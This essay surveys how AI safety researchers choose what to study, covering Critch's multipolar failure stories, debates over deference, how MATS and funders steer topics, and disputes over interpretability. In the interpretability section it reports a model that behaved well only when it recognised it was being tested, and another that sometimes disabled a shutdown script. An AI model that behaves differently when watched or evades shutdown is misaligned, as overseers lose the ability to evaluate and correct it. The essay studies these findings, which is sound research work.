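The 2020 post contained no concrete story of how interacting systems might cause extinction. The following March, Critch (2021) supplied several in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the main one, companies adopt software that can do a manager's job, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and eventually use up things that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. It makes little difference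 which company leads, or whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, because competition pushes towards the same result. Changing one company's AI might therefore not be enough to prevent it.

Christiano and Kosoy thought the story described ordinary misalignment. They asked why an automated chief executive would let the shareholders starve if it was trying to do what they wanted. Critch answered that each board would tell its AI to check in less often, because meetings slowed the company down, while wishing that the other boards would stop doing the same. He regarded this as a failure to bargain that research on cooperation could help prevent. Another commenter thought that honest AI advisers would warn governments in time, and that so few governments would need to agree that a deal would be feasible.

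Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control over their technology this century until humanity died out. He estimated at most about a 3 per cent chance that a single power would take over the world. Someone with the reverse estimates could accept much of his reasoning and still prefer alignment research.

### "Not the most valuable" and "don't work on it"

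In the comments on the second post, Critch complained that alignment researchers kept misunderstanding him. When he said that alignment "isn't the most valuable thing on the margin", they thought he was telling them not to work on it, and replied that it was the most valuable thing. He said he was trying to change a situation in which almost everyone who worried about existential risk worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation. He added that perhaps he should just ask people to encourage both. Christiano agreed that this would probably meet less resistance.

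But Christiano didn't think people had misheard. Critch had said he would be persuaded that the next deep-thinking researcher should choose alignment over cooperation only if the biggest technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want. Critch didn't expect that to happen. Christiano thought this was "pretty similar to saying" that one shouldn't work on alignment.

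Critch's claim was about what the next person to enter the field should work on, so its implications depend on the reader. He told Christiano that companies still needed people like him on alignment, and he didn't want to convert researchers who were already working on it. An established alignment researcher could accept all of this and carry on as before, but a student who hasn't chosen a topic is being advised to work on something else.

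Christiano's other point is harder to answer. In 2020 Critch called contributions to preference learning and to robustness "not particularly helpful" to existential safety, and said much the same of alignment in general. Because he scored neglect separately, this implied that the work would do little good even if hardly anyone else were doing it. That is a stronger discouragement than Christiano's "much less urgent" in 2018, and Critch made it while defending neglected areas.

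In 2020, Critch gave preference learning 1 out of 10 for neglect and also called the work unhelpful. He could have made a milder case from the score alone, which was enough to suggest that the next researcher work on something else. But he believed the work was unhelpful, and if he had not said so, readers would have missed the opinion that most distinguished him from his colleagues.

Shah gave another reason for the pushback. He thought Critch was "saying something I believe to be false" to a large audience, and he wanted to correct it. He hadn't felt that Critch was telling him to change jobs. Asking people not to discourage work on a neglected problem may draw the same response, because colleagues who think the problem is unimportant will want to say so.

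Shah also guessed that, for any one person, the choice between alignment and coordination matters less than which of them interests that person more. Critch agreed enthusiastically. Christiano had read both posts as attempts to change what junior researchers work on, and hoped the argument in the comments would help them decide. Critch accepted that description. He had considered writing a dialogue to present both sides, but thought the real disagreement was turning out better.

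### Peers and students

Christiano said he hadn't taken Critch to be advising him or Shah to leave alignment. He said he would care much less about that than about a researcher at CHAI, as Critch was, arguing that CHAI's students shouldn't work on alignment. Christiano gave no example of a student whom Critch had turned away from alignment, and Critch had stated in the 2020 post that he wasn't speaking for any institution.

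Still, the distinction is useful, because a student is less free than an established researcher to reject Critch's ranking. If Critch tells Christiano that alignment is unhelpful, Christiano can reply with several thousand words of objections, as he did, and continue his work. A student may need Critch to approve her topic, help her when she gets stuck and give her a reference when she applies for a job, so she has good reasons to follow his ranking even if she privately doubts it. He doesn't have to pressure her, because she can read his scores and work out which proposal he would rather supervise.

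Public rankings can also reach students through people who didn't write them. Soon after the 2020 post appeared, a commenter said a friend had just asked him what to study for a PhD. He had suggested interpretability and now planned to send the friend Critch's post, which may well have confirmed his suggestion, since interpretability tied for the highest mark. Another reader, reviewing the 2021 post, said he had made everyone he had mentored on alignment study it, although he found some of its assumptions unconvincing. Assigning a post one partly disagrees with leaves students freer than telling them which topics to avoid, and it shows them a problem they might otherwise have missed. A second reviewer, however, considered the post a distraction from bigger problems.

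### How the forecasts compare with later work

The community paid attention to Critch's posts. LessWrong included the 2020 post among the best of its year. MATS linked to the 2021 post in a strategy curriculum in March 2024, and other writers were still linking to it two years later.

Related research had begun before Critch wrote his second post. He praised *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper by Allan Dafoe and several DeepMind researchers, for bringing together people who worried about existential risk and people who trained groups of interacting AIs, and he hoped for more such collaborations. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems and their users can work together despite having different goals. Critch had also warned in 2020 that machines which cooperate well with one another might leave people "gradually disenfranchised". In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues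 described a similar worry, which they called gradual disempowerment. They argued that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government as these come to depend less on human work, without any single AI seizing power.

The number of people doing this kind of work still seems small. *Aligning what?*, an undated entry in a survey of research agendas, describes attempts to apply the idea of alignment to institutions, markets and cultures as well as to individual AIs. It lists Kulveit among the researchers and estimates that there are five to ten full-time workers. This estimate covers only one agenda, so it leaves out many academics who study social choice or train interacting AIs. It also includes some people who study competing drives inside a single AI.

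By contrast, Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, the closest current counterpart to preference learning, which Critch rated low. He had forecast that preference learning would not be neglected at all by 2030, because companies would pay for it. The headcount is consistent with that forecast but doesn't confirm it, because his neglect scale measures progress against need, and 500 people may still achieve less than the problem requires.

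None of Critch's ten areas matches gradual disempowerment exactly. The nearest are probably social choice and accountability, for which he forecast moderate neglect in 2030, at 4 and 5 out of 10. His remark in the 2021 comments is easier to compare with a headcount. He suspected that researchers focused on existential risk would continue to neglect questions about many people delegating to many AI systems for at least three to five years, partly because Christiano was so sceptical of the work Critch recommended. That period ended between 2024 and 2026, and an agenda with five to ten workers roughly fits his prediction.

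Given these headcounts, the logarithmic formula used earlier for alignment and value corruption implies that the next researcher would do more good in the smaller agenda if it is at least about a forty-fifth as important as iterative alignment. Many people who doubt Critch's stories might accept that it is. One of his critics, though, thought that AI systems aligned with their individual users could do the technical work on cooperation later. If so, the area could have almost no researchers for years without much loss. But there may be little time left for that work by then if, as Critch argues, companies will deploy such systems as soon as they are reliable enough for their owners.

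## How newcomers and independent researchers choose what to study

Christiano worried more about Critch's effect on students than on established colleagues. Few students have described how senior people's opinions affected them, but two researchers who entered AI safety around 2018 and 2020 later wrote about it in detail. Alex Turner decided he had deferred too much to senior people, while Neel Nanda nearly gave up because he thought he wasn't allowed to defer at all.

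### What Turner deferred to

Turner left computational chemistry partway through his PhD, after finding an adviser who would let him work on AI safety regardless of the effect on his funding. *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (Turner, 2022) describes the mistakes he made over the next four years.

One of Turner's mistakes was trying to catch up with people he admired, among them Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. They seemed to know a lot of maths and physics, so he studied topology and geometry, partly from curiosity and partly because he felt obliged to learn as much as they knew. A commenter who felt partly responsible for this kind of pressure said he had studied science largely because he found it exciting. He guessed that spending the same hours on applied maths and computer science would have helped his research more.

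Turner also "filtered the world through a status lens". If a comment by a respected person confused him, he assumed that he had misread it. He would agree in conversation that people should think for themselves, but he didn't let himself think that a respected person's claim was obviously wrong. The same caution affected his own views in 2022, when Quintin Pope brought him a new approach to alignment based on how human values form. After a few days Turner noticed that he expected Pope to be broadly right, but was holding back because he thought a properly sceptical person wouldn't believe alignment could be solved. He gave the approach about a 5 per cent chance of being a fairly short path to a solution, and decided to publicise it quickly even though he would probably end up looking a little silly.

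Turner says he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. (Impact measures are meant to stop an AI from having large side effects.) He doesn't blame deference for the delay, and says that the work was comfortable and had clear boundaries, and that he enjoyed proving theorems. In 2019 Daniel Filan had advised him to put together a complete picture of the alignment problem. Turner felt unready and kept reading papers, so he would have done better to defer to Filan. One commenter doubted that the power-seeking work was a mistake, since a formal paper had helped convince machine learning researchers that the risk was real.

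Turner says deference wasted some of his time and made him slow to trust good ideas, but he doesn't describe anyone's ranking of problems keeping him away from a neglected one. There could still be an indirect effect, because someone who is afraid of criticism has a reason to prefer topics where a proof is either right or wrong, and few neglected problems are like that.

He started to change in the spring of 2022. He gives an example of the new habit: when he read that dogs salivate at food by instinct, he doubted it. In about eight minutes, he found an account in Pavlov's original lectures of puppies that had been raised on milk and did not salivate when shown meat. A newcomer who doubts that a particular problem is the most urgent in AI safety has no such quick way to check.

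### Nanda's opposite problem

In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda (2022) recalls that when he was entering the field, people told him to form an "inside view". He takes this to mean an argument from reasonable basic beliefs to a conclusion that doesn't rely on trusting other people. He says the advice caused him "paralysing uncertainty and anxiety". He thought that before he graduated he had to work out for himself whether AI safety was a real problem and which research direction was best. The experts contradicted one another, so he thought most of them had to be wrong about something and he would have to do better. Working on a problem because clever people endorsed it seemed low-status. He could also have had a safe career in quantitative finance that he knew he would enjoy.

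Nanda got past this by taking a year out to do three internships in a row, on mathematical theory, fairness and bias, and interpretability. A researcher at OpenAI told him that he had also started without clear views and had formed them gradually at work. Nanda ended the year with several offers and joined Anthropic to work on interpretability with Chris Olah. He wasn't sure this was the best option, but the work excited him and he expected to be able to leave within months if it went badly.

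The rival hypothesis explains this choice quite well, since Nanda had an offer, a mentor and a subject he liked. He was also free to experiment because, unlike many newcomers, he could always go back to finance.

The advice to think for oneself also reaches newcomers through people they respect. Nanda took it so seriously that he almost left. Turner agreed with it out loud but kept deferring. People who are embarrassed to defer may hide it rather than stop.

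Both men stayed in the field and did well. Turner is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Robert Wiblin introduces Nanda as the leader of a safety team there who has mentored 50 junior researchers. If Nanda had gone into finance, he would probably never have written about how he formed his views. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* describes the less happy outcome, but such accounts are rare, and someone who quietly dropped an interest in value corruption would have even less reason to publish one. These stories are good evidence that the pressures exist, but they can't show how common the pressures are or how many people left because of them.

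### Keeping two answers apart

A newcomer who asks an expert which problem matters most could get either of two honest answers. Michael Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, calls one an independent impression, meaning what the expert would believe if they ignored the fact that other people disagree, though they may still consider those people's reasons. The other is the expert's all-things-considered belief, which also gives weight to what other people think and how far the expert trusts them. Aird tries to keep track of both, to report his independent impression even when experts disagree with it, and to say which one he is giving. EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the distinction to a blog commenter, Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factor in everyone else's.

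Aird gives an example from his own work. His independent impression was that a dystopia from which humanity never recovers might be more likely than extinction, and that people should give such risks more priority. Few others who had thought hard about existential risk seemed to agree, so he moved partway towards their view and used that adjusted view to guide his research. He still sometimes reported his independent impression, because otherwise his community might become too uniform and too sure of itself.

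Suppose a student thinks problems X and Y are equally likely to be the more important one, and that each expert's independent impression is right two times in three. She asks five experts, and all five say X. If they reached their views separately, the odds in favour of X are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32 to 1, and she should be 97 per cent confident. If four of them are repeating what the fifth told them, the odds are only 2 to 1, and she should be 67 per cent confident. She can't tell which is the case unless the experts say where their opinions came from.

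The two beliefs are hard to keep separate in practice. Commenters on Aird's post suspected that they would blend over time, as other people's conclusions came to feel like one's own. One commenter suggested that people who contribute mainly by sharing opinions should concentrate on arguments and partly ignore what others believe, because this would make their opinions more useful to others, even though their own decisions would suffer.

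Another commenter questioned whether the all-things-considered belief should guide the choice of research topic. If everyone acted on an independent impression, the spread of researchers over problems would roughly reflect everybody's judgement, whereas people who all act on the same pooled belief may crowd into the most likely option. Aird replied that people differ in what they are good at. Suppose Alice thinks X matters most and Bob thinks Y does, but Alice is far better suited to Y. If they trust each other's judgement, it may be best for Alice to work on Y and Bob on X. Aird thought a portfolio approach could prevent crowding. The commenter said this also requires knowing where people already work, and suggested treating a job or grant as a sign that somebody with an overview sees a shortage. That rule is of little use for an illegible problem, which may have no jobs only because nobody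 with money has noticed it.

### Admitting that one is deferring

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about ten years on the hardest technical questions in alignment, says deference affected his choice of topic. When people asked him in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, he gave a chain of technical reasons. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) wishes he had answered "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that" and added that it seemed interesting and he knew maths. The technical reasons were true, but they hid how much of the field's apparent agreement came from Yudkowsky. Benson-Tilsen thinks this helped produce a correlated failure, in which the field put too much into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

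He accepts that people will keep deferring, since nobody can become an expert on every question that matters to them, but he asks them to say when they are deferring and to whom. If someone names Yudkowsky, for example, a listener can examine his view and check that he really holds it, instead of arguing with "everyone". In a sequel, *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), he suggests that a person challenged on a borrowed opinion should name its source and invite the critic to debate the source. This would take some pressure off newcomers like Nanda, who could respectably start work without a complete argument.

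Dai objected in the comments that Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had been obvious at the time, and that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have studied the strategic questions first. He held Yudkowsky largely responsible for the deference, because Yudkowsky wrote very confidently and didn't push back when people followed him too closely. Benson-Tilsen answered that each of those questions could take a career, and that he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. But if Dai is right that Yudkowsky's confident writing encouraged deference, naming one's source doesn't correct for that.

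Dai also asked whether being paid by an organisation Yudkowsky had founded had made a difference. Benson-Tilsen said he had taken the salary as an obligation not to defer. Still, his job, a suitable skill and a leader's example all gave him reasons to choose the same topic, and he was recalling his motives nine years later, so it is hard to know how much the example alone influenced him.

### Whom people say they follow

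Surveys of whom people in this field defer to have mostly covered timelines, which are forecasts of when very advanced AI will arrive. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people were treating one another's forecasts as independent when nearly all of them came from the same ten or so people. He used the post to advertise a survey, open to anyone, in which respondents ranked the three people they deferred to most on timelines. It received 91 responses from EA Forum and LessWrong users in October 2022.

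*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports that, when asked whose views on timelines they deferred to, respondents most often answered "myself" or Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report forecasting AI by comparison with the human brain. Each of these answers was at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky formed a middle group, well ahead of everyone else. Clarke and McCaffary placed Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in a cluster named after Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The three held views that rested on similar assumptions or arguments, so there were fewer separate sources than names.

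The survey's sample wasn't representative, and respondents could decide for themselves how much they had to check someone else's view before calling it their own. Commenters thought that some respondents had claimed independent views because it's cool to have them, and that less-known people on the list were themselves following the famous ones. Both effects would make the survey understate deference.

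The survey is only indirect evidence of how people choose problems. People can accept Cotra's forecast and still choose their own topic, since that choice, unlike a forecast, also depends on their skills and taste. But someone who expects AGI within a few years has less reason to start on a problem that will take twenty, so adopting other people's timelines could lead researchers away from slow, neglected problems even if no one has called those problems unimportant. Benson-Tilsen believes that most of the field's resources are already allocated on the presumption that AGI is less than ten years away, and that fewer people have reached this view independently than it seems.

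*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarises interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how things might go wrong and what the field should do. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer met more opposition to standard views than expected and found the field more divided than an outsider might infer. The interviews didn't measure whom anyone deferred to, but they suggest that a newcomer who thinks she is following a consensus may be following only one side. Benson-Tilsen saw many newcomers at workshops ask established researchers, himself included, what they should work on. He never found a way to make them see that they were "downloading a consensus".

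### How a training programme settles the topic

Many newcomers never choose from the full range of problems, because they apply to a programme that has already narrowed it. The first MATS autumn fellowship, in 2026, offered ten weeks of mentored research with a stipend of $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. In its advertisement, MATS calls reducing risks from powerful AI "one of the world's most urgent and talent-constrained challenges", which is a claim about the priority of the whole field. MATS narrows the choice further by having applicants choose among research tracks, each with a page that sets out its research agenda and names its mentors. Two of the tracks were new that autumn, one on biosecurity and one on founding organisations and building the field.

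About 2,200 people applied for the previous MATS cohort, in summer 2026, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned working analysis. Those who passed two rounds of screening applied to particular mentors, who ranked them, and about 120 received offers. Fellows can steer their projects once they arrive, but applicants whose interests match no mentor's are unlikely to be accepted. The choice of mentors therefore strongly influences what fellows study.

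In an interview with Jacob Haimes, Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, explained how the programme chooses mentors. Early on, he tried to work out how Coefficient Giving made its funding decisions and to build a better version. He set up a committee of experts the funder consulted or would have consulted, and MATS still uses it. Haimes worried that MATS was choosing mentors to please its funder. Kidd denied this, saying that for at least two and a half years Coefficient Giving had trusted the process and MATS had not consulted it on these decisions. But even without interference, a programme and a funder that rely on similar experts will tend to have similar blind spots. A student with an unusual topic who is turned down by both may take this as two independent judgements against her when it is closer to one.

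Published figures cover fellows' careers in more detail than their topics. MATS reported that 52 per cent of the presentations in its winter 2023–24 programme featured interpretability research. This shows that interest was concentrated there, but not whether fellows wanted the subject or took it because many mentors offered it.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 72 people, or 46 per cent of alumni of the first four MATS programmes, replied to a survey in 2024. Of these, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in alignment or control and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Together these make 78 per cent, but people who had left the field were probably less likely to reply. If none of the alumni who didn't reply was doing such work, the share among all alumni of those programmes would be 36 per cent. More recently, Kidd said that 80 per cent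 of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10 per cent had founded organisations or teams. None of these figures shows whether alumni kept working on the topic they had studied as fellows.

In late 2025, alumni also described how MATS had helped them. In the unsigned analysis, 32 credited it with better research skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The respondents had volunteered, so they were probably among the more successful. The CV, connections and reference are useful mainly because other people recognise them, and they will help less if a fellow later moves to a problem that her mentor and contacts don't know.

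### Working without an institution

Nearly three in ten of the early MATS alumni who responded to a survey were doing independent research. Independent researchers have to persuade a funder to pay for work on a neglected problem, even though they seem freer than anyone to take one up. Kidd told Haimes that researchers can most easily persuade funders with an excellent paper and a reference from a top researcher. Many large nonprofit funders give people starting new projects three to six months of seed money to produce something that works.

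Someone who wants to study metaphilosophy would find all this difficult, because hardly anyone could write her an informed reference and six months may be too short to produce a result that outsiders can recognise. She would also have to start her next application well before the money ran out, and she would need readers to tell her where she was going wrong. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), Benson-Tilsen tells people who want to work on the most difficult parts of alignment to expect less funding, mentorship and collaboration, because those parts tend to be illegible. He suggests doing some more legible work on the side. If the sacrifice is too great, he would rather they said so than took a loosely related job and persuaded themselves that it addressed the hard problem.

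Location adds to the difficulty. Kidd advises anyone in the United States who wants a job in technical AI safety to move to the San Francisco Bay Area, but admits that not everyone can afford to. Researchers there tell one another things they don't publish, sometimes because their honest opinions would look bad. Haimes, who lives in Colorado and works remotely, asked whether people like him were out of luck. Kidd recommended a three-month visit through a programme, or a remote programme such as SPAR, but thought remote contact could not fully replace being there.

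Some influences on what newcomers study would remain even if every prominent researcher stopped ranking problems in public. Rents near San Francisco would stay the same, and funders would still give short grants to people without a track record, because a short grant limits their losses. A paper on metaphilosophy would still be hard to follow, although it would also lose the readers that a famous person's praise might have brought. The availability of supervision depends partly on past claims, because newcomers can find mentors only in subjects that earlier researchers chose, and some of those researchers presumably chose after hearing what was urgent.

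Persuading a funder depends most directly on priorities, but those priorities need not be stated publicly. A funder who can't judge an unusual proposal will ask experts, whose private rankings can decide the outcome. Applicants might even be worse off when experts keep their rankings private, because they can't answer objections they have never seen. Kidd said it was very hard to find anything worth funding that Coefficient Giving had not funded, but he also said that many things that deserve money don't get it, partly because people struggle to reach the network of advisers. If the people looking for gaps ask the same advisers what is worth funding, they will miss many of the same projects.

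### When a newcomer should defer

Nanda came to think that newcomers should often defer to others. He finds it fairly easy to identify people who are cleverer than he is and have thought about a question for longer. A PhD takes several years to give someone an inside view of one narrow area, and whether AGI threatens humanity's existence is a harder question than most thesis topics, so nobody could expect to settle it before starting work. If AGI may arrive soon, spending years on that question first would also leave less time for research.

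Nanda's best argument concerns skill. If ten good AI safety researchers all believe different things and only one is right, a newcomer who can't tell which should give each a 10 per cent chance. But Nanda says she will do better to pick one at random and adopt that person's outlook completely than to act on a mixture of all ten. This depends on researchers becoming more productive as they go deeper into an agenda. If output rose in proportion to time, a year split evenly over ten agendas and a year spent on one picked at random would have the same expected value. If output rises with the square of the time, the split year yields 1 per cent of a full year's output on the right agenda. The random choice has a 10 per cent chance of yielding all of it, which is ten times as much on average.

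A mentor makes it easier for a newcomer to go deeper into a topic. Nanda says that access to Olah's advice and intuitions made him a far more effective researcher, and that a mentor's purpose is to give newcomers a way of thinking they can later build on. But if most newcomers go to the two mentors with the most places, few will work on the other eight agendas, much as the chemists in Kitcher's example all crowded into one method.

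*Dangers of deference* (2022) describes how deferring to others hurts the newcomer herself. If she adopts an opinion without learning the detailed reasons for it, she can't use it well to guide her work or revise it correctly when new evidence appears. A student who has learned only that a problem is urgent won't know which version of it to study, or which results should make her stop.

Nanda's advice on whom to trust is to consider how much feedback people get from the world. He is more willing to disagree with moral philosophers than with algebraic geometers, because mathematicians find out whether their proofs work. By this test, a newcomer should usually defer to an experienced researcher about how to run an experiment or whether a result will hold up, but she has much less reason to defer about which problem matters most, since no one has yet found out who was right.

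When the same mentor teaches the method and chooses the problem, it is hard for a newcomer to defer on one without deferring on the other. She can defer on both for a while, because spending ten weeks on a known problem commits her to little. Nanda recommends spending about 10 per cent of one's time on strategy and forming one's own views, which is one week of a ten-week fellowship. Benson-Tilsen warns that people often go years without questioning the assumptions that direct their research, and by then they are too settled in it to change.

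## Interpretability as a popular field, and calls to move people out of it

Training adjusts billions of numbers inside an AI model until it performs well, but developers can read each number without knowing what it does. Interpretability researchers record the model's internal activity on different inputs and look for patterns that match a concept or a step in its reasoning. Then they alter those patterns to see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives an example from the team's own research, the claim that a single direction in a model's activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If the claim is correct, removing that direction should make the model comply. The most ambitious work in mechanistic interpretability, as researchers call it, aims to reverse-engineer a whole network so that people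 can follow how it gets from input to output.

### Why newcomers chose it

Critch expected interpretability to have plenty of researchers by 2030, but it was already crowded with newcomers by 2023. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reports in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an AI safety training course, were about interpretability in June 2023. Apart Research, which runs weekend research contests, drew 3.12 times as many people to its interpretability events as to its others. The following winter, just over half of the presentations at MATS featured interpretability.

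These figures come from different programmes within about a year, so they show that interpretability was popular but not how fast its share had grown. A critic of the field chose most of them.

Prominent people recommended interpretability, and newcomers also found it easy to start. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay harshly critical of most alignment research, calls mechanistic interpretability probably the "most broadly respected direction in the field". An event page for a discussion of Segerie's post says that interpretability is easy to teach, needs very little equipment or preparation, and can be published in ordinary scientific journals. A beginner can study GPT-2, a small model that anyone can download. Segerie says he chose the field roughly because he had a background in maths and machine learning and wanted to reuse it. He later taught the subject and thought he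 had steered too many students into it.

The organiser of the latest ARENA course gave a different explanation in the comments on Segerie's post. Interpretability was a natural choice, the organiser wrote, because students had spent a lot of time around people doing interesting interpretability research and the projects were mainly meant to teach engineering. The organiser then joined Nanda's interpretability group at MATS. Google DeepMind's team suspects that many researchers find this kind of science the most appealing.

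Ease of entry and available mentors seem to explain newcomers' choices better than claims of importance. Critch had rated accountability as highly as interpretability, but a student with a laptop can't in one weekend produce a result on how to hold companies responsible. Apart Research presumably presented all its contests as useful for AI safety, but one topic still drew three times as many people. Claims of importance probably mattered more earlier, when the future mentors were choosing their own subjects.

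### Segerie's case for going elsewhere

Nanda had listed 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risks from AI, and Segerie rejected nearly all of them. He usually objected that a more direct method would achieve the same thing. People often justified interpretability as a way to catch a model that deceives its users, but Segerie thought that if a company ever found such a model, it would probably do so by questioning the model. He cited the safety researcher Evan Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, on which only the top two levels would help against deception, and thought the field had reached level two.

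He also doubted that researchers could make a model safe by listing everything it represents and looking for dangerous items. A model that responds strongly to pictures of guns may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising guns. And he thought the research could do harm by giving people a false sense of control or helping companies build more capable models. He recommended doing technical work to support regulation, testing for dangerous capabilities, and explaining the risks to the public.

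His claim about where people should work is milder than his title. He wanted some researchers to stay in interpretability. He thought too many junior people were choosing it, but he was less sure that too many senior people were.

Richard Ngo, who works on theories of intelligent agency, strongly disagreed with the post. He argued that nobody can list the uses of a scientific breakthrough in advance, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. He considered interpretability the best hope of a principled understanding of how these models work. But he agreed, based on Segerie's figures, that junior researchers were probably putting too much effort into it.

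Ngo thought people chose interpretability mainly because they saw no alternative that looked as promising. He thought the best way to correct the balance was to explain why other directions were worth working on, whereas Segerie had mostly just listed them. Segerie conceded that he hadn't yet made the positive case for governance work. Ngo's approach is useful for anyone who wants to move people out of a field, because a student who reads 20 objections to interpretability has a reason to leave but still doesn't know what to work on instead.

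Segerie had also asked Google DeepMind for a written plan of what its interpretability work would achieve. Shah, who by then worked there, replied, speaking for himself, that the work was mainly a bet on new tools that could lead to safety techniques. *Against Blanket Arguments Against Interpretability* replied at greater length that anyone making such a broad critique has to show that interpretability would fail to help in the vast majority of plausible futures, so a defender only needs plausible assumptions under which it helps.

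Segerie later reviewed his own post and said that some of its claims had become incorrect. He had grown more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept.

### Why the Google DeepMind team changed direction

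Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed with the results. The team had judged progress mainly by how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce a model's internal activity using few features. The accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much was enough, and after six months the team had learned little about whether the method would work. They learned more once they tried it on practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on sparse autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

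In December 2025, the team said that they had given up on complete reverse-engineering as a goal and now choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. They test their progress on "proxy tasks", experiments on today's models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. They start with the simplest methods and try a more complicated one only when those fail.

Their main example is Anthropic's 2025 test of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers compared its internal activity on a pair of contrasting prompts, treated the difference as the model's internal signal for being tested, and subtracted it while the model was running. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders, which many people had worked on for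 years, did no better than this one subtraction. The Google DeepMind team admits that the subtraction could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, though they doubt it.

In another case, the team explained a model's behavior by reading its written reasoning, without needing to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. From its reasoning, the team found that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. Segerie had said something similar in 2023 about looking for simpler methods.

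Google DeepMind's claim about priorities is worded more carefully than most claims in the earlier disputes. The team calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several", says it shouldn't stop, and addresses the next researcher who shares the team's goals. It also says which of its assumptions matter, such as wanting research to be useful within about ten years. This fits what Dai asked of Christiano in 2018.

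The team says the objection that ambitious work may not be overcrowded is fair and hard to judge, and they infer crowding partly from researchers' tastes. They also acknowledge that Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which did the Sonnet work, follows its curiosity and uses practical tasks mainly as a final check. They attribute the group's success to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and expect that few readers have either.

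Ngo objected again, because he thought that asking how each project will be useful steers people away from the most important discoveries. Neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be used for. Dai was wary of curiosity for a different reason: given his argument about illegible problems, he thought that researchers who follow it without enough strategy could do harm. The Google DeepMind team concedes that Ngo's point "might be true" and would like part of the field to keep doing undirected science, though its members disagree about how much to do. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post from Stanford, makes the related point that people who prefer to just build better models should still hope that someone else is trying to understand those models.

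### The case for insisting on one hard problem

The Google DeepMind team thought interpretability researchers had aimed too high, but Nate Soares of MIRI had earlier made the opposite complaint. His *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) goes through more than a dozen research plans and argues that most don't address the problem he expects to kill everyone. He calls this problem the sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities start to work in many areas that its training never covered, but the goals that its training gave it don't carry over as well. He compares this to human evolution, which selected for having children and produced a species that invented birth control. He says nobody knows how to build an AI that would reliably keep making as much diamond as possible after such a change, even though diamond is much easier to define than honesty or human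 welfare.

Soares thought hardly anyone was working on the problem, though he didn't think it was extraordinarily hard. He summed up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed". He said he would be more optimistic if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated approaches, even if he expected each one to fail.

The arithmetic supports him, if the approaches really are unrelated. Give each a 1 per cent chance of success:

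> chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.99^n

If approaches succeed independently and each has a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is about 5 per cent with five approaches and 63 per cent with a hundred. Suppose instead that every approach relies on one shared assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and that, if it is true, each approach independently has a 10 per cent chance of working. Each approach still has a 1 per cent chance of success, but the chance that at least one of a hundred works is only about 10 per cent. So persuading more people to work on a hard problem adds a lot of exploration only if they don't all adopt the persuader's view of how to solve it.

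Soares does not explain in detail why researchers avoid the hard problem, but John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) offers two explanations. Wentworth compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

His first explanation doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same time on an easier problem, gets results, and keeps his funding. Suppose that 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems, and that each year 80 per cent of those on easy problems continue but 20 per cent of those on hard ones do. After two years, 32 people are working on easy problems and 2 on hard ones. A visitor would find 94 per cent of the field working on easy problems and might mistake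 this for an expert consensus about what matters.

In this model, forceful claims also have a limited effect. If someone persuades 90 of the 100 newcomers to start on hard problems, fewer than four of them are still working on those problems after two years, while about six of the ten who started on easy problems remain. Raising the share who stay on hard problems each year from 20 to 60 per cent would do much more. Even with the original even split, 18 people would still be working on them after two years. Insisting that a problem is urgent might help people persevere, but they would also need funders who can wait for results.

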